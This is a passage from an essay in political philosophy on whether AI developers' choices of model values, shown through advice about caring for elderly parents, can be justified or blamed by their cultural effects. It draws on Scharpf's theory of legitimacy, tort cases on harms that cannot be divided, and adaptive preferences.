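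Political scientists have a similar problem when they ask why anyone should obey a government. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, finds two answers in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy justifies authority by who takes part, so binding decisions should come from the "authentic expression of the preferences" of the people they bind. Output legitimacy justifies authority by its results, so decisions should serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation can't.

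Choosing a model's values gives a company some power over what a great many people read and think, so it's reasonable to ask what justifies that power, even though a developer doesn't govern anyone and nobody has a duty to obey a chatbot. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that the need for justification grows with the importance of the interests at stake. A company therefore needs more justification for shaping a model's advice on who should look after an elderly father than for shaping its choice of metaphors, which needs very little.

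Few users had any say in the values of the models they use, so a developer may prefer to point to results, such as happier families. Critics could apply the same standard and point to lonely fathers.

### The argument that the loop rules out judgement

One argument would stop both sides:

1. Results can justify or condemn a choice only if someone can attribute them to it.
2. Models and culture keep influencing each other, so nobody can attribute a cultural change to a developer's choice.
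3. Cultural results therefore can't justify or condemn a developer's choice of values.

The claim that results need attribution is broadly right. A government doesn't earn authority from a run of good weather, for example. Scharpf worries that as voters lose influence over policy, elections may be decided by share prices, unemployment or even floods, whether or not the government had anything to do with them. He considers this a loss of accountability.

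But people also judge choices by the results the chooser could have expected. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still acted badly. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators of complex systems may have to act before a harm has fully appeared, much as lockdowns work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least. If a developer had good reason to expect that its model's advice would leave more old people alone, critics could object without waiting twenty years to see whether it did.

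Whether the loop prevents attribution depends on what "attribution" means. The loop often makes it impossible to divide the whole change between the developer and everyone else, since a joint effect has definite shares only when the separate contributions add up to the whole. But it doesn't prevent us from working out what would have happened if the developer had chosen differently.

The argument works only if the word has the same meaning throughout, and judging by results requires only the second meaning. If a mechanic leaves a car's brakes loose and this contributes to a crash, we can blame the mechanic without calculating what percentage of the crash was due to the brakes.

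Measuring the difference is still hard, especially for outsiders without access to the companies' records. That is a good reason to withhold both praise and blame in a particular case, so a developer that keeps its records private can't expect credit for benefits such as happier families.

### Comparing a choice with its alternatives

Scharpf uses this kind of comparison to judge treaties. Three countries would prefer a policy at 1, 3 and 5 on a scale, and without an agreement the policy for all of them will stay at 0. Each country's loss is the distance between the policy it gets and the one it wants. A treaty at 3 cuts the total loss from 9 to 4, but it leaves the first country worse off, with a loss of 2 instead of 1. If the other two each pay it one unit, all three do better than they would without a treaty.

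Scharpf notes that no single government can truly answer for the outcome, because they all had to agree. Voters in the third country can still judge their government's decision to sign. They wanted 5, got 3 and had to pay, but their loss is 3 instead of 5.

The same test applies to a developer's choice, but the result depends on which alternative the choice is compared with. In the two-equation example, the developer's effect looked much smaller when the alternative was a rival's input than when it was no input at all. A developer facing criticism will naturally prefer the comparison with the rival.

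That defence can excuse too much. Suppose three companies' models all favour boundaries, and the framing will spread as long as at least two of them do. If one company changed its model, the framing would still spread. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own choice made no difference, even though the three choices together caused the spread.

One response is to compare what happened with what would have happened if all three companies had given duty and boundaries equal weight. This comparison lets us judge the industry's practice, and it may support common rules more than it supports blaming any one company.

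### How courts treat harms they can't divide

Courts have long dealt with defendants who say that someone else might have caused the harm. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), silica dust had damaged a steelworker's lungs. Some of the dust came from hammers, for which his employer wasn't at fault, and some came from grinders whose extraction system the employer had failed to keep clear. Nobody could separate the effects of the two sources. Britain's highest court held the employer liable because the grinder dust had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning one that was more than negligible.

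Under joint liability, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of the people responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards another man, and a shot hit his eye, but nobody could tell whose it was. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable for all the damages unless he could show that he hadn't caused the injury.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980), a case about DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell had developed a tumour, which she blamed on the DES her mother took while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills.

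The court wouldn't apply the hunters' rule unchanged, because perhaps none of the companies before it had made those pills. It also refused to treat the companies as acting together just because they had relied on one another's tests and marketing methods. Instead, it created market-share liability. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay damages in proportion to its share unless it proved it hadn't made the pills. A company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million judgment. The majority reasoned that each company would then pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

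Three of the seven judges dissented. Frank Richardson objected that a company might have to pay even if it probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury.

These cases show that courts can hold someone responsible without working out who caused which part of a harm. The steelworker's case is the closest match to the loop, because several sources of dust contributed to one result. In *Sindell*, by contrast, a single company may have made all the pills that caused the harm, and the problem was finding out which company.

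Market share would also be a poor measure of cultural influence. All the companies made DES to the same formula, but models' output differs in content and persuasiveness. A small company whose model argues strongly for boundaries could change more minds than a large one whose model barely mentions them. Liu and Han's experiment also suggested that a model may not have much control even when it supplies most of the text.

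A more serious problem with the comparison is that a change in family values isn't plainly an injury in the way a tumour is. Some daughters may escape years of mistreatment, while some fathers may die alone. Mosk's main reason for shifting the cost was that negligent companies should bear it rather than an innocent plaintiff. People can also reject a chatbot's advice, whereas Sindell had no choice about a drug her mother took before she was born.

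The law therefore supports holding developers responsible for effects they helped to cause, but it doesn't settle whether those effects were bad. Critics have a stronger case when they point to results that people on both sides would regret, such as more old people going without food or medical care.

### Does a model only mirror its culture?

A developer might reply that its model only reflects what people already think. This defence has some appeal as a claim to input legitimacy, because a model that follows public opinion may seem more democratic than one whose values a few employees chose.

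Reflecting a culture involves choices. Weidinger and colleagues point out that people who influence which training data is selected exercise power, because some communities appear in it much more than others. They also note that a model can mirror language accurately and still cause harm if the language is unfair.

A model that perfectly reflects a culture can still change it. In the two-equation example, part of the culture's leaning began with people and came back to them through a model. The developer didn't choose the direction of that part, but its model made the leaning stronger.

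The mirror defence weakens further once the culture contains the influence of earlier models. When the developer's input and the culture's input are both 1, the model takes 0.875 of its leaning from the culture. That 0.875 includes 0.25 from the developer's own input, which people had picked up from earlier models and put into their writing. So nearly 30% of what the developer calls a reflection of the culture is its own earlier influence. The figures are invented, but the same thing will happen to some degree wherever people take up a developer's values and its later models learn from those people.

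This matters less for a company releasing its first model, which can truthfully say that it had no part in shaping the current culture, although its rivals may have. A company that has released popular models for years can't say that. It could train only on text from before ChatGPT, but it would then be choosing to have its model reflect the values of 2022.

A developer could still defend itself more narrowly by arguing that people would have written much the same things whatever values it had chosen for its model. Evidence could support this claim about the difference its choice made.

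### When models influence their own judges

Suppose that in 2040 most people approve of how models talk about ageing parents. The developers will probably cite this approval as evidence that they chose well, but it is weaker evidence if the models persuaded people to approve.

Suppose that, without any influence from models, people have an 80% chance of approving of well-chosen values and a 40% chance of approving of badly chosen ones. Someone who thinks the values are equally likely to be good or bad, and then learns that one randomly chosen person approves of them, should raise the probability that they are good from 50% to 67%.

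Now suppose models lead half of the people who would otherwise have disapproved to approve, whether or not the values are good. The chance of approval rises to 90% for good values and 70% for bad ones. The same person's approval then raises the probability that the values are good to only 56%.

Disapproval is as informative as before. Without the models' influence, it was three times as likely for bad values as for good ones (60% against 20%), and with their influence the ratio is the same (30% against 10%). So if models turn critics into supporters but not the reverse, the remaining complaints should count as much as they would have without that influence.

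The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a related test for governments, the Critical Theory Principle. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if the power itself produced that acceptance. Williams was writing about coercive power, which chatbots don't have. But Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, defends a version based on evidence. He argues that powerful people who shape the beliefs that support them become judges in their own affairs, which makes them unreliable. His example is a patriarchal family teaching that "father knows best".

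That example also counts against the older view of family duty. A daughter's belief that she owes her father care may come from an upbringing that served his interests. If approval of the models' values is suspect because models encouraged it, approval of the older values may be suspect for a similar reason.

Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene argue instead, as Rossi explains, that people's support can make power legitimate even when that power helped produce the support. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in distinguishing people who obey out of fear or self-interest from people who believe their rulers have a right to rule. Applied to models, their argument would give weight to the daughter's approval because she sincerely believes in boundaries, wherever she got the idea. Ignoring her opinion because of its origin could be disrespectful.

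Sincerity may be enough to show that she accepts the model's values, but not that they were well chosen. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's test as a counterfactual question about whether people would still accept their rulers without being subject to force. The equivalent question here is whether people would approve of the models' values without having been influenced by models. Asking people who never use chatbots would help, but some of them will have read the columnist who borrowed the boundaries idea.

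### Adaptive preferences and upbringing

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to fit their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people who have lived with deprivation for so long that they say they are content. Their contentment is poor evidence that society treats them well.

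Being persuaded by a chatbot usually differs from adapting one's preferences to limited options, because persuasion gives people a new idea and takes no option away. The two are more alike when a model narrows what people consider, as the slanted assistants did in the co-writing experiment. For example, a daughter might prefer setting limits because the model never suggested asking her brothers to help. But the philosopher Serene Khader has warned against assuming that people with adaptive preferences can't make real choices of their own.

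The obvious reply is that every upbringing shapes the standards by which people later judge it. Kanwal and Tran point out in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that societies deliberately change what people want, for example by teaching children tolerance or discouraging smoking. They also cite feminist research on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about care. If outside influence were enough to discredit approval, nobody's approval of anything would count, including approval of the values people held before chatbots.

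This reply shows that influence alone isn't a good objection, but some kinds of influence may be worse than others. A child hears competing views because parents, teachers, priests and newspapers often disagree, whereas a few models give similar advice to hundreds of millions of people. Parents can see what a school teaches and campaign to change it, but most developers don't publish their training data. Scharpf stresses that political debate needs to be public and open to challenge, and choices about training often don't meet either condition.

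On the other hand, anyone can ask a chatbot for the opposing view, and people who grew up in a town with one church and one newspaper may have heard a narrower range of opinions than ChatGPT offers. Whether models reduce the range of views people encounter is partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ from place to place.

How people came to change their minds also matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes changes that come from learning or reasoning from changes that leave people no better informed. A view isn't wiser than the one it replaced just because people hold it later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that AI should follow changes that reflect well-formed preferences, such as those people reach after considering all the information in front of them.

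Suppose the daughter learns that models tend to favour boundaries, then hears a good case for duty and another for sharing the work with her brothers. If she still prefers boundaries, her approval is better evidence than before. Like anyone, she will still weigh these arguments by standards that others helped to form.

### Judging how developers choose values

When the results are hard to judge, critics can also look at how a developer chose its model's values. Scharpf argues that, in a democracy, one kind of legitimacy can't fully make up for the lack of another. Even a developer whose model clearly improved family life could therefore face fair criticism for giving the public no say. Independent central banks also make important decisions with little public participation. But legislators usually set the banks' goals and can take away their independence, while developers mostly set their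 own goals.

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third standard, throughput legitimacy: how well the decision-making process works, including whether it is accountable, transparent and open to consultation. Publishing a model's intended values, as Anthropic does, makes the process more transparent but doesn't by itself give the public any influence over those values.

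Asking the public also has a circularity problem, because a citizens' panel in 2040 would hold views that models had helped to form. A developer could reduce the problem by consulting people before it releases a model and recording their answers. The new model couldn't have influenced those answers, although earlier models may have.
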